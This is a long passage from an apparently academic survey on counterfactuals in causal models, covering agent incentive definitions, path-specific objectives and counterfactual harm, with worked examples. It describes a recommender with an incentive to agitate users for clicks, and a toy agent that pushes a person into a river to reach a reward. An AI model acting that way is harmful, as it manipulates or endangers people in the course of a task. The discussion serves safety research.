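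Adding probabilities to the theory provides the rule that chance accounts lacked. Once we hold fixed all the causes of an outcome, the result under one treatment is independent of the result under the other. If recovery has no causes besides the drug, the helped share is p(1 − q), where p and q are the recovery rates with and without the drug. For the 70/50 trial this is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%, and Ana would have had a 70% chance of recovering with the drug. The independent model gave the same figures but no reason for them. Here the reason is that Ana's failure to recover is no evidence about how she would have responded to the drug.

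The condition is very strong because the model must be causally complete, meaning that it leaves out no cause of recovery. For a patient, it would have to include her age, her genes and the state of her liver. Beckers (2025) says in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* that completeness is easiest to establish for systems that people built, such as computer programs and some manufacturing processes.

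Beckers agrees with Dawid that modellers shouldn't invent noise variables with no known counterpart in the world just to make an equation deterministic, but agrees with Pearl that a general theory of counterfactuals is possible. Someone who believes in counterfacts, or basic facts about what would have happened, could still reject the independence rule, because nothing obviously prevents such facts from being correlated between treatments.

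The advantage mostly disappears when the model may omit causes. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, prove that deterministic and nondeterministic models then allow the same joint distributions of treatment and potential responses. For the trial, the share of patients helped is again between 20% and 50%. So the bounds derived from response types hold even if no patient has a response type.

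The new models allow assumptions that deterministic ones can't express. Watson and Beckers consider a margin condition, under which no hidden state makes an outcome nearly certain. If every patient's chance of recovery is between 10% and 90% both with and without the drug, the share of patients helped in the trial must be between 27% and 43%. In a deterministic model, every chance is 0 or 1 once the noise is fixed, so the condition can never hold.

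They also weaken monotonicity, assuming only that the drug never lowers a patient's *chance* of recovery. For the trial, their formula then gives a range of 20% to about 39%. The upper end corresponds to a population in which the drug is certain to cure 20% of patients and does nothing for the other 80%, who have a 62.5% chance of recovery either way. In this population, about 19% of all patients would recover without the drug but not with it. The drug has no effect on these people, and their two outcomes differ only because the model draws each one separately. If they count as "harmed", then an inert pill could also harm patients in this sense.

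To test the margin condition, Watson and Beckers fitted a model of education and income to census data, then hid people's age, which affects both. The range for the share of people whose income depends on their education narrowed from 16 percentage points to 3 when they used the true margin of about 12%. In practice nobody would know the true margin. The data can show that a margin is too large for any model to fit, but a margin that passes this check may still be wrong. The range may then not contain the true share.

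### What Bell's theorem rules out

Physicists have tested one kind of claim about measurements that nobody made. A source sends pairs of entangled particles to two distant laboratories. In each laboratory, a physicist chooses one of two measurements, and either measurement gives +1 or −1. Suppose that every particle has a definite result for both measurements, including the one that nobody performs, and that this result doesn't depend on the choice made in the other laboratory. Call the first particle's results A and A′ and the second's B and B′. Then for every pair of particles:

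AB + AB′ + A′B − A′B′ = A(B + B′) + A′(B − B′) = 2 or −2

One of the brackets is always 0 and the other is 2 or −2, so the average over many pairs must lie between −2 and 2. Physicists cannot measure all four products on a single pair, so they estimate the average of each product from a different set of pairs. This also requires assuming that the choice of measurement is unrelated to the hidden properties of the particles.

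Quantum mechanics predicts a value of up to 2√2 (about 2.83), and experiments have repeatedly found values above 2, so at least one of the assumptions must be false. This result is a later version of a theorem that John Bell proved in 1964. People sometimes summarise it as a refutation of "counterfactual definiteness", the idea that unperformed measurements have definite results.

The summary is too strong, because the theorem and the experiments rule out only locally determined results for unperformed measurements, assuming the choices of measurement are independent of the particles' hidden properties. Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic interpretation of quantum theory, gives definite answers about what a measurement would have shown, but those answers can depend on what happens in the distant laboratory. Giving up definite results isn't enough to save locality either. If local factors fix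 only the chances of each result, and the two particles' results are independent given those factors, the average still can't exceed 2.

The theorem therefore limits what a local version of Stefánsson's counterfacts or Stalnaker's logic could look like, but it doesn't refute either. It also gives reason for caution about Beckers's theory, which assumes that common causes, once fully specified, leave no unexplained correlation between their effects. Entangled particles violate this assumption if the common causes are local and unrelated to the choice of measurement, though Beckers doesn't claim that it holds everywhere.

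Bell's theorem is irrelevant to whether the missing answer exists for a single coin or the 70/50 trial. It shows that no joint distribution of the four results fits the data under its assumptions, but infinitely many joint distributions of Y_0 and Y_1 fit the trial data.

### A guess, a convention or a mistake

These positions differ on what an analyst is doing when she chooses one of the models that fit, and on what the 40–100% range for Ana means.

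| Position | Choosing one deterministic model is | What the range for Ana represents |
|---|---|---|
| Pearl | a guess about a fact | ignorance that knowledge of the mechanism could reduce |
| Stefánsson and the Molinists | a guess about a fact | ignorance that may be impossible to remove |
| Stalnaker | a convention, if the facts don't settle her response | answers that are equally acceptable |
| Lewis and Hájek | a mistake, if her recovery was chancy | at most, uncertainty about her chance of recovery |
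| Skyrms and Leitgeb | a convention, useful for calculation | uncertainty about how patients' chances differ |
| Dawid | a mistake, if she reports the result as a fact about Ana | nothing that the trial should be used to estimate |
| Beckers | a mistake if no causes are missing, otherwise a guess about them | ignorance of the missing causes |

An analyst can treat some of the uncertainty in a model as unmeasured fact and the rest as chance. Ana's recovery might depend partly on a liver enzyme that nobody measured and partly on events that nothing settled in advance. A guess about the enzyme could be right, and a blood test might show it. Any uncertainty that remains once her enzyme level and every other cause are known is like the untossed coin, and no test of Ana could show which model has the right coupling for it.

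## What non-uniqueness does to claims about an agent's incentives

Some definitions of an AI system's incentives rely on counterfactuals, so researchers who use them can't drop these questions as easily as someone who thinks there is no fact about what the drug would have done for Ana. For example, to determine whether a program that recommends posts gets clicks partly by changing its users' opinions, they compare a user's opinion with the opinion the same user would have had after a different post. Two causal models can therefore predict the same results for every experiment but imply different incentives for the program.

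### Decisions and utilities in a causal model

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses such cases with structural causal influence models. These are structural causal models with two special kinds of variable, decisions and utilities. A decision has no function until an agent chooses one, called a policy. Utilities are numbers, and the agent chooses its policy to maximise their expected sum. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe before deciding, and every variable has its own independent noise. Once the agent has a policy, the result is an ordinary structural causal model, so we can ask any counterfactual question about it.

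Dawid proposed an early version of these models in 2002, two years after objecting to potential responses. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) also traces them to work by Koller and Milch on games with several agents.

The recommender is one of the main examples in *Agent Incentives*. Here is a small version with invented numbers. The recommender shows each user a neutral or polarising post (D), which may leave her agitated or calm (O). Both the post and her mood affect whether she clicks, and a click is worth 1.

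| | Neutral post | Polarising post |
|---|---|---|
| Users it leaves agitated | 20% | 60% |
| Click rate among agitated users | 50% | 60% |
| Click rate among calm users | 30% | 20% |
| Overall click rate | 34% | 44% |

The optimal policy is to show everyone polarising posts.

### Four questions about an agent

Everitt and colleagues define four concepts, each of which concerns one variable X in the model:

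| Concept | Question |
|---|---|
| Value of information | Could the agent get a higher expected utility if it observed X before deciding? |
| Value of control | Could it get a higher expected utility if it could also choose how X is set? |
| Response incentive | Under every optimal policy, is there some case in which the decision would have been different if X had been different? |
| Instrumental control incentive | Under every optimal policy, would the expected utility change if X took the value it would have had after some other decision, while everything else responded to the actual one? |

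There is a response incentive on X if, for every optimal policy, D_x(u) ≠ D(u) for some value x and some noise setting u. An instrumental control incentive is defined using a nested counterfactual. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) says this incentive exists if, for every optimal policy, there is an observation o that can occur and an alternative decision d for which E[utility_{X_d} | o] ≠ E[utility | o].

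The recommender has an instrumental control incentive on users' moods. Suppose users see polarising posts, but each user's mood is what it would have been after a neutral post. Then 20% are agitated, and the click rate is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 28% instead of 44%. The 16-point difference is the natural indirect effect through mood.

Value of information and value of control need only interventional distributions. For a policy π that chooses decision d with probability π(d | o) after observation o, the expected utility is

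Σ P(o) · π(d | o) · E[utility | o, do(D = d)],

summed over observations and decisions. To find the value of information, we add X to the observations and see whether the best achievable sum goes up. To find the value of control, we also let the agent replace the function for X. Because the noise terms are independent, this leaves every other variable's distribution given its direct causes as it was. All of these terms describe what happens under one setting at a time, so models that agree on every intervention give the same answers.

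The two incentives are different because each combines two settings for the same unit. D_x(u) ≠ D(u) compares the decisions about one applicant in two worlds, and utility_{X_d} takes X from one world and everything else from another. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) acknowledges Robins and Richardson's objection to such quantities but says the thesis can't always avoid them.

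A policy has the same expected utility in all models that agree on all interventions, so those models have the same optimal policies. The choice of noise model therefore can't change how an expected-utility maximiser acts, only our description of what the agent is responding to or of how its decision produces the result.

### A decision that may depend on sex

Suppose a program decides whether to admit applicants to a course. X is an applicant's sex, coded 0 or 1, Z is the result of a test, and D is the decision. The program observes only Z, and its utility is 1 if D = Z and 0 otherwise. Let C be a fair coin, independent of everything else, and consider two models:

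- Model A: Z = C
- Model B: Z = X xor C

Both models fit the graph with arrows X → Z → D and arrows from Z and D to the utility. In Model A, Z does not depend on X, which the graph permits.

The models are interventionally equivalent under every policy. They differ only in the function for Z, and in both, Z equals 1 with probability 1/2 whatever X is. With independent noise, the distribution after any intervention is the product of the distributions of the variables we haven't set, each given its direct causes. These distributions are the same in both models, so their product is too.

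The only optimal policy is D = Z, which always earns 1. Take an applicant with X = 0 and C = 1. She has Z = 1, so the program admits her. If X had been 1:

- In Model A, Z would still have been C = 1, and the program would have admitted her.
- In Model B, Z would have been 1 xor 1 = 0, and the program would have rejected her.

The same calculation works for the other three combinations of X and C. So Model A has no response incentive on sex, but Model B has one, and in Model B every decision would have been reversed.

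This carries over to counterfactual fairness, which Everitt and colleagues define as P(D_{x′} = d | o, x) = P(D = d | o, x) for every decision d, every pair of attribute values x and x′, and every observation o that can occur with x. They prove that all optimal policies violate this condition exactly when there is a response incentive on the attribute. In Model B, when d is admission, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1 for an applicant with Z = 1, so every optimal policy is counterfactually unfair. In Model A, the optimal policy is counterfactually fair. An auditor would find a 50% admission rate for both sexes under either model, even if she could assign sex at random.

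The models can differ on whether there is a response incentive only when both sexes pass the test at the same rate. If 70% of one sex and 50% of the other passed, with no hidden common cause, some applicants' results would have to depend on their sex, so every model would have a response incentive. The share of applicants whose decision would change would still depend on the model. It equals the sum of the helped and harmed shares from the drug trial, which is 20% in the best-matched model, 50% in the independent one and 80% in the opposed one.

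Exactly equal rates would be a strange coincidence in nature, but in this field a designer may pick tests or train models so that both sexes pass equally often. This is the one case in which the rates don't show whether sex matters.

### A variable that may carry the effect

The second pair concerns control. An agent makes a decision D, which may affect W. X copies W, and the utility is 1 if X = W and 0 otherwise. For example, W could be a user's taste and X the topic she searches for. C is again a fair coin.

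- Model A: W = C
- Model B: W = D xor C

Both models fit the graph with arrows D → W → X and arrows from W and X to the utility. They differ only in the function for W. In both, W equals 1 with probability 1/2 after either decision so, as before, the models agree on all interventions.

X always equals W, so every policy earns 1 and every policy is optimal. Consider the policy of always choosing D = 0, and ask what would happen if X took the value it would have had after D = 1:

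- In Model A, X_1 = C and W = C, so they match and the utility stays at 1.
- In Model B, X_1 = 1 − C and W = C, so they never match and the utility falls to 0.

The definition requires such a difference for every optimal policy, including random ones. If the agent in Model B chooses D = 1 with probability q, then X_0 matches W with probability 1 − q, and X_1 matches it with probability q. At least one of these probabilities is below 1, so Model B has an instrumental control incentive on X and Model A has none.

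The trouble is that W is a recanting witness, since it affects the utility both through X and directly.

The problem remains if we replace the coin's even odds. Suppose W = 1 has probability 70% after D = 1 and 50% after D = 0. For an agent that always chooses 0, the utility with X_1 is 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2 in the best-matched, independent and opposed models. These are all below 1, but the loss ranges from 0.2 to 0.8. With other utilities, the sign of the effect can change too. If a mismatch is worth 2 when X = 1 and −1 when X = 0, the same three models give 1.2, 1.05 and 0.9, so the effect through X is a gain in the first two and a loss in the third. A model with a helped share of 40% gives exactly 1, so the incentive disappears.

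Model B's "incentive" may not be an incentive in the ordinary sense. The agent gets a utility of 1 whatever it does, in both models, so it has nothing to gain from influencing X. The definition tests whether utility depends on the decision's effect through X, and that dependence doesn't by itself give the agent a reason to act.

### What the graph can rule out

Everitt and colleagues give a graphical test for each concept. The tests use the idea of an uninformative observation, one that says nothing about the utilities the decision can affect once the agent knows its decision and its other observations. Each test gives a condition for the concept to be possible:

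- Value of information: X is not an effect of the decision, and it would not be an uninformative observation if the agent could see it.
- Value of control: a directed path leads from X to a utility, after we delete the arrows into the decision from uninformative observations.
- Response incentive: a directed path leads from X to the decision, after the same deletion.
- Instrumental control incentive: a directed path leads from the decision to a utility through X.

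The paper illustrates the tests with a program that predicts students' university grades from their gender and high school. In the hypothetical cohort, race affects which school a student attended, the school affects the student's education, and gender has no effect on grades. Gender is uninformative, so there is no response incentive on it, even though a badly chosen policy could use it. Race has a path to the prediction through the school, so a response incentive on race is possible. Race has no value of information, because it adds nothing to a prediction that already uses the school. If the designers hide the school from the program, race gains value of information because it would improve the prediction, but the prediction can no longer respond to race.

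These tests don't depend on the noise model because they are weaker than the definitions. A graph passes if at least one model that fits it has the incentive. If it fails, no model that fits it has the incentive, whatever the coupling. In the proof for instrumental control, Everitt and colleagues construct such a model by taking any path from the decision through X to a utility and letting each variable copy the one before it. Both graphs in the worked pairs correctly pass, because Model B has the incentive in each case.

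A negative result is therefore much stronger than a positive one. *MONA* (2025) uses the test to compare ordinary reinforcement learning with a method that optimises each action only for its immediate results and an overseer's approval. By its theorem, the action at step i under the new method has no control incentive on any later state or reward. This holds under every noise model because the graph has no suitable path. The theorem also states that an ordinary agent does have a control incentive on all later states and rewards, but the test establishes only that it could have one.

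The tests also assume that the graph correctly shows which variables each function uses. If an analyst draws an arrow only where some experiment shows an effect, she will find no effect of D on W in the control example and leave out D → W. She will then conclude that an instrumental control incentive is impossible, which is false in Model B.

Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning* describes a case with the same structure, in which someone bets on a fair coin. Whichever way the coin lands, changing the bet would change whether she wins, but her chance of winning is 50% with either bet. An influence diagram, the older kind of decision graph that records only probabilistic dependence, can therefore leave out the arrow from the bet to the win.

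In an appendix, Everitt and colleagues show a related danger. Two diagrams can make the same predictions for every policy but imply different incentives, because one omits an arrow from X to the utility. An experimenter who could set X directly would detect that omission, but no experiment on the model's variables would reveal the missing arrow from D to W.

More recent work doesn't always specify the functions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. In its basic set-up, a diagram and a policy give a joint probability distribution over the variables. This distribution is enough to compare policies by expected utility, but it would not distinguish Model A from Model B in either pair.

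### When experiments settle a control incentive

The graph can sometimes do more than rule out an incentive. If all noise terms are independent and there is no recanting witness, the mediation formula gives the value of utility_{X_d}. The recommender satisfies both conditions, and the formula produced the 28%. A cause that the decision can't affect, such as a user's age, doesn't prevent this calculation if the analyst has recorded it and averages over it.

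The independence condition could fail unnoticed here, just as a hidden gene could break it in the enzyme example. If a hidden trait determined both who becomes agitated by neutral posts and who clicks on polarising ones, the true value could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. The recommender would still have a control incentive on mood, because the value could not reach 44%, but the indirect effect could be anywhere from 4 to 44 points.

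This makes it easier to establish that an incentive exists than how strong it is. Everitt and colleagues say that their graphical results can't be used to compare the strength of different incentives. A platform that wanted to know how much of its revenue came from agitating people would have to assume something about individual users that its experiments can't check.

### Training on path-specific effects

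If designers put a nested counterfactual into the training objective, the noise model can affect what the agent does as well as how we describe it.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose an objective for variables they call delicate, where it is hard to write down a good reward and easy for deliberate action to do damage. A person's political beliefs are an example. The objective scores an action by the utility it would bring if the delicate variable behaved as it would have after a default action. In the recommender, with neutral posts as the default, polarising posts score 28% and neutral ones 34%. An agent trained this way shows neutral posts, because it gets no credit for the extra clicks from agitated users.

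Under the conditions above, experiments can identify such effects when there is only one time step. Farquhar and colleagues point out that recanting witnesses make this impossible over several steps. For example, whether a user returns tomorrow may depend on today's post, and may affect both her later opinions and her clicks.

The consequences are visible in the control example with 70/50 odds. Let X be delicate and D = 0 the default, and add a bonus of 0.4 for choosing D = 1. An ordinary agent chooses D = 1, which earns 1.4. The path-specific objective gives D = 1 a score of 0.4 plus the probability that W_1 = W_0:

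| Score under the path-specific objective | Best-matched | Independent | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| D = 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D = 1 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

An agent trained in the simulator with the best-matched noise model would choose 1, while an agent trained in either of the other two simulators would choose 0. No experiment could show which simulator was most accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues reply that designers can assume independence between worlds in a simulated environment, and that milder assumptions may give bounds. They also suggest replacing the true counterfactual with a simulation of how the delicate variable would evolve under a trusted policy, a rule for how it normally changes, or its present value. A strength of all three substitutes is that the agent's action can't influence the value the objective uses, so the incentive to control the delicate variable disappears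 even if that value is a poor estimate of the true counterfactual.

If the substitute value comes from a separate random draw, the objective also becomes an average over ordinary interventions, so experiments can determine it, but it is then a different objective. In the example, a separately drawn X matches W only half the time even after the default action. D = 0 therefore scores 0.5 and D = 1 scores 0.9, so the agent chooses D = 1 under any noise model.

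Farquhar and colleagues tested the frozen version in a toy world where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person blocks the short path, which is worth 10, and the long path is worth 1. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent takes the long path because its objective treats the person as still blocking the short one, even if pushed. If the person has already fallen into the river through a random slip, the path-specific agent takes the short path.

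Farquhar and colleagues then tried all three substitutes on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users' preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, while accuracy stayed about the same and training took less than 15% longer. But preferences drifted somewhat even when recommendations were completely random, because the simulation makes users like whatever they see. Removing an incentive makes an agent safe only if the delicate variable can withstand side effects, and they say it is hard to prove that the variable can.

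### Howard canonical form

Decision analysts encountered the same non-uniqueness decades earlier, while working out what information is worth paying for. A smoker can't find out whether she will get lung cancer before deciding whether to quit, since the outcome depends on the decision. But she might take a test that shows how her lungs respond to smoke. In 1990 Ronald Howard introduced what is now called Howard canonical form, a form of influence diagram that can represent such a test. It makes every variable downstream of a decision a deterministic function and moves the uncertainty into separate variables that the decision can't affect. Heckerman and Shachter generalised it and called these mapping variables. For the smoker, the mapping variable is her response type, such as getting cancer only if she smokes.

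Heckerman and Shachter point out that mapping variables usually require extra probabilities, such as the one share of patients that the drug trial does not determine. The value of information can depend on that share. Suppose a doctor in the 70/50 trial could buy a perfect test of each patient's response type. Without the test, the best policy is to treat everyone, and 70% recover. With it, the doctor would withhold the drug from patients it harms, and everyone would recover except those who don't recover with or without the drug. The recovery rate would then be 70% in the best-matched model, 85% in the independent one and 100% in the opposed one, so the test is worth 0, 15 or 30 percentage points.

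This is consistent with the earlier result about value of information, because once the response type is itself a variable in the model, the three versions give it different distributions and are no longer interventionally equivalent. The doctor has no data on that variable before buying the test. Heckerman and Shachter suggest asking the decision maker for the extra probabilities, which fits the subjective approach of decision analysis, but we can't use trial records to check whether her answers are right.

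Howard canonical form is also too narrow for some of the newer concepts. It requires deterministic functions only for variables downstream of a decision, so it doesn't determine how a decision would have responded to a change in something upstream. Everitt and colleagues extended the functions to all non-decision variables, partly to define response incentives.

### Knowing the mechanism

The most natural reply is that designers of AI systems aren't in the position of doctors, because they wrote the reward function and chose the inputs, and so know much of the causal structure. Everitt and colleagues make this point about the graph, and say that it partly removes the need to know the causal relationships.

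The reply works completely for some parts of a system. If a program computes Z from an applicant's recorded sex and a stored random bit, an engineer can change the sex, keep the bit and rerun the program, which quickly distinguishes Model A from Model B. The reply also works for behaviour that is reliable enough. Everitt and colleagues note that a response incentive can be desirable, for example when an AI system should respond to its shutdown button. If the system always stops when someone presses the button and never stops otherwise, every model implies that the button makes the difference between stopping and continuing in every case.

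But designers usually know a system's inputs and objective better than the causal steps between them. The recommender's designers know what it observes and what it gets credit for, but not the function that turns a post into a user's opinion. The grade predictor's designers know that it uses the student's high school, but not which school a particular student would have attended if her race had been different. A detailed simulator doesn't supply this knowledge by itself, since its programmers may have chosen its random numbers for convenience.

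### Definitions that use interventions alone

A more radical option is to define incentives without cross-world comparisons. Value of control is already defined this way, but Carey and colleagues object that it includes things an agent can't bring about. For example, a chess program would benefit from controlling whether its opponent resigns immediately, even if no move could make that happen.

We could also require that changing the decision shifts the distribution of X. Two ordinary experiments, one varying the decision and one setting X, would then be enough to test for the incentive. The recommender would still have an incentive to control moods, since polarising posts raise the share of agitated users from 20% to 60% and agitated users click more on them. The agent in the control example would have no such incentive under either model, because the decision leaves the distribution of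 X unchanged. Similarly, we could count a decision as responding to sex only if changing everybody's sex would change the admission rate.

These definitions would always give the same verdict for models that agree on all interventions, but they miss effects that cancel out. A recommender whose posts agitated 30% of users and calmed a different 30% would appear not to influence moods, though it had changed the moods of 60% of its users. Measuring more about the users would reveal the effect if the two groups differed in some recorded way, such as age, because the posts would then shift the distribution of moods within each group. Otherwise, the platform could not tell this recommender from one that changed nobody's mood.

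## Counterfactual definitions of harm, intention and responsibility

If a recommender agitates some users and calms an equal number of others, the agitated users could still complain that it harmed them. They would be comparing how they are with how they would have been without it, and the most widely accepted philosophical account defines harm by this comparison. A rule for AI systems or doctors that uses this definition requires counterfactuals that experiments do not determine.

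### Harm compared with a default action

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the philosophical account into a formula. An analyst first picks a default action ā, such as giving no treatment. If an agent took action a and the outcome was y, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) · max{0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y)},

summed over the outcomes y* that the default might have produced, where U is the utility of the person affected. Cases in which the default would have been worse count as zero and don't offset the harm. Benefit is the same with the subtraction reversed, and expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's gain in expected utility over the default.

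The main example from Richens and colleagues is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom survive anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but Treatment 1 harms nobody, while Treatment 2 harms 10%, because half of the people it kills would have survived without it. According to the paper, doctors systematically prefer Treatment 1 for this reason.

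The doctors in this story know how each treatment works. If they had just the trial results, with 80% survival on either treatment and 50% on neither, they could conclude only that each treatment harms between 0% and 20% of patients. The 10% figure also assumes that Treatment 2 is equally likely to kill people whether or not the disease would have killed them.

To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from its utility, where λ is the agent's harm aversion. They contrast this with ordinary risk aversion in an example where Alice invests $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it, or make a clever trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received. An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies by 20, which could turn a loss of $100 into one of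 $2,000. A risk-averse assistant never makes the clever trade, and may cancel the investment. A harm-averse assistant never reduces her expected return, and makes the trade if its harm aversion is high enough. The counterfactual is easy to calculate here because the outcome of every option follows from the same market return by simple arithmetic.

The 70/50 trial is harder. Take no drug as the default, and score recovery as 1 and non-recovery as 0. With λ = 1, a harm counts twice as much as a benefit:

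| | Best-matched | Independent | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients the drug harms | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Score for giving the drug | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| Score for withholding it | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Harm-averse choice | give | give | withhold |

An agent with a simulator built on the opposed model would withhold the drug, and no trial could show that its simulator was wrong. The agent gives the drug if the harmed share is below 0.2/λ. If λ is below 2/3, it gives the drug under every model that fits the trial. Above that, its decision depends on the model. The decision also depends on the choice of default. If the drug were already standard care, withholding it would be the action that can harm people, and the agent would give the drug under every model.

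Richens and colleagues also applied their method to aripiprazole, a drug for schizophrenia, using a dose-response model learned from trials. A dose slightly below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. The harm figures depend on additive noise, which assumes a coupling between each patient's outcomes at different doses that can't be checked with trials.

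### Agents that score only what happens

Most machine learning systems maximise an average score that depends on the situation, the action and the actual outcome, which Richens and colleagues call a factual objective. They prove that any such objective can lead to needless harm after some change in how actions produce outcomes, even if the agent retrains afterwards. Harm is needless if another action has less expected harm and at least the same expected utility. The theorem requires a default action and two others, and excludes cases where one action is better than another whatever the outcomes.

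The proof relies on models that agree on all experiments. For a simplified version, suppose half of patients recover whether they are given no drug, drug A or drug B. In one model, A has no effect, while B harms 25% of patients and helps another 25%. In the other, the drugs' effects are swapped. A factual objective gives each drug the same score in both models. If it favours one drug, it therefore favours the harmful drug in one of the models. If it scores them equally, it allows the harmful drug in both.

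Richens and colleagues conclude that safe agents need counterfactual reasoning. But an agent that reasons counterfactually and learns only from experiments couldn't tell the two worlds apart either. The harm-averse agent does better in the theorem because it has the correct causal model, which it couldn't learn from the data. In an appendix, Richens and colleagues suggest using the largest harm consistent with the data when the model is unknown. The agent then never exceeds its accepted ratio of harm to benefit, but it sometimes rejects a harmless treatment. With λ = 1, it would reject the drug in the 70/50 trial even if the best-matched model were true.

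### Actual causes and a default utility

Comparing outcomes with and without an action gives odd results when something else would have caused the same damage. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, in which Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits him. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so by this comparison the heart attack did not harm him.

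Beckers and colleagues instead use Halpern's definition of actual causation, which lets us hold some variables at their actual values while changing the suspected cause. The cannonball did not kill Batman. If we hold that fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

An event then harms someone if the outcome is worse for them than a default utility and the event, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. The default utility separates harming someone from failing to benefit them. If Batman decides not to give Robin a set of golf clubs, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but he isn't harmed, because he had no reason to expect any. If Batman had bought him clubs every season, the default could be higher, and not giving him a set could count as harm.

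Richens and colleagues use a default action, so an agent that takes the default can never cause harm. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor who follows the guidelines may still harm a patient who has a rare allergic reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition sometimes attributes harm to harmless actions and is too hard to compute for most machine learning models. (They handle cases like Batman's with path-specific counterfactuals.)

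*Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) calculates that Treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and Treatment 2 harms 20%, compared with 0% and 10% in the account by Richens and colleagues. The 20% includes people whom the disease would have killed if Treatment 2 hadn't. The 16% comes from the 20% of patients whom Treatment 1 fails to save, 80% of whom Treatment 2 would have cured if responses to the two treatments are independent. That independence is another assumption about the coupling.

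In the 70/50 trial, however, a default utility can make the uncertainty irrelevant to the choice. Suppose the default is recovery and the model contains only the drug and the outcome. Giving the drug harms between 0% and 30% of patients, and withholding it harms the 20% to 50% whom it would have helped. The second figure is 20 points higher than the first in every model that fits the trial data, so an agent that minimises expected harm always gives the drug.

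### Should doctors weigh this kind of harm?

*Personalized Decision Making* (Mueller and Pearl, 2022) argues that doctors should consider how an individual would respond with and without a treatment, not only the average effect. In its best-known example, a drug raises survival from 21% to 49% among both women and men. Combined with these figures, records of patients who chose whether to take the drug show that it harms no women but kills 21% of men, all of whom would have lived without it.

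Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call this approach "dangerously misguided". They defend the standard rule of choosing the treatment with the better expected outcome for similar patients. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, add that when the outcome is death, more people will generally die under a policy that gives extra weight to counterfactual harm. In the opposed model of the 70/50 trial, for example, the harm-averse agent withholds the drug, and 20 more people in every 100 fail to recover.

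The example with men and women may not need response types. Of every 100 men, 49 took the drug and lived, and 21 declined it and lived. The trial implies that only 49 would live if all 100 took it, so none of the decliners would have lived had they taken it. The drug's average effect on decliners is therefore negative, and the standard rule is already enough to rule out giving it to them. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (Sarvet and Stensrud, 2024) proves more generally that the two approaches always give the same answer on whether the data show harm.

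Agreement about proven harm does not settle cases where harm is possible but unproven. Dawid and Senn object that the harmed share is usually unknown, so a rule that depends on it is rarely usable. Watson and Beckers answer that the rule needs only an upper limit on that share. With λ = 2, which Dawid and Senn also use, a doctor should treat if the harmed share is less than half the average effect. The data Dawid and Senn present to show that the share is unknown put it below that threshold.

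Watson and Beckers also pair the 49/21 trial with invented records in which the average effect is positive for both takers and decliners. The threshold for the harmed share is 14%. With the trial data alone, the upper bound on this share is 21%. Adding the records lowers it to 16%, which is still above the threshold. Assuming that the drug never lowers anyone's chance of survival reduces the bound to 11.5%, so the doctor should treat. The rule is therefore usable in more cases than its critics suggest, but here the decision depends on an assumption that the data can't confirm.

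Other critics argue that weighing counterfactual harm is irrational even when the probabilities are known. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) discusses an example by Gelman and Mikhaeil in which someone must play Russian roulette with one of two guns, which carry a 1/6 and a 1/7 chance of death. The player gets full credit for choosing the more dangerous gun and surviving when the other would have killed them, and half credit for the reverse. If the two guns' results are independent, the expected credit is 5/42 for the more dangerous gun and 3/42 for the safer one, so maximizing expected credit means choosing the more dangerous gun.

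Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers look reasonable in a different setting. Suppose 86% of arrestees would avoid rearrest if a judge required cash bail, and 83% would if the judge simply released them. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest for 14% of people and causes one for 12%, and a judge might give more weight to harm the state causes. But that judge would need to be confident about independence, because the same rule would recommend bail if bail never caused a rearrest.

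Comparing treatments in pairs can also produce a cycle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, describe three options for latent tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 (death) to 6 (cured without side effects):

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for a sixth |

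Strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for at least half of patients, weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for at least half, and giving no treatment does better than giving weak antibiotics for at least two thirds. These minimums hold under every coupling, so knowing the true model would not remove this cycle. Ranking the options by average utility can't produce a cycle.

Koch and colleagues prove that preferences over complete lists of potential outcomes can satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice, including transitivity. The cycle appears when the standard of comparison changes with each pair of options. Measuring every option's harm against one fixed default also prevents cycles, because each option then has a single score, but the choice of default must be justified.

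### Which losses data can evaluate

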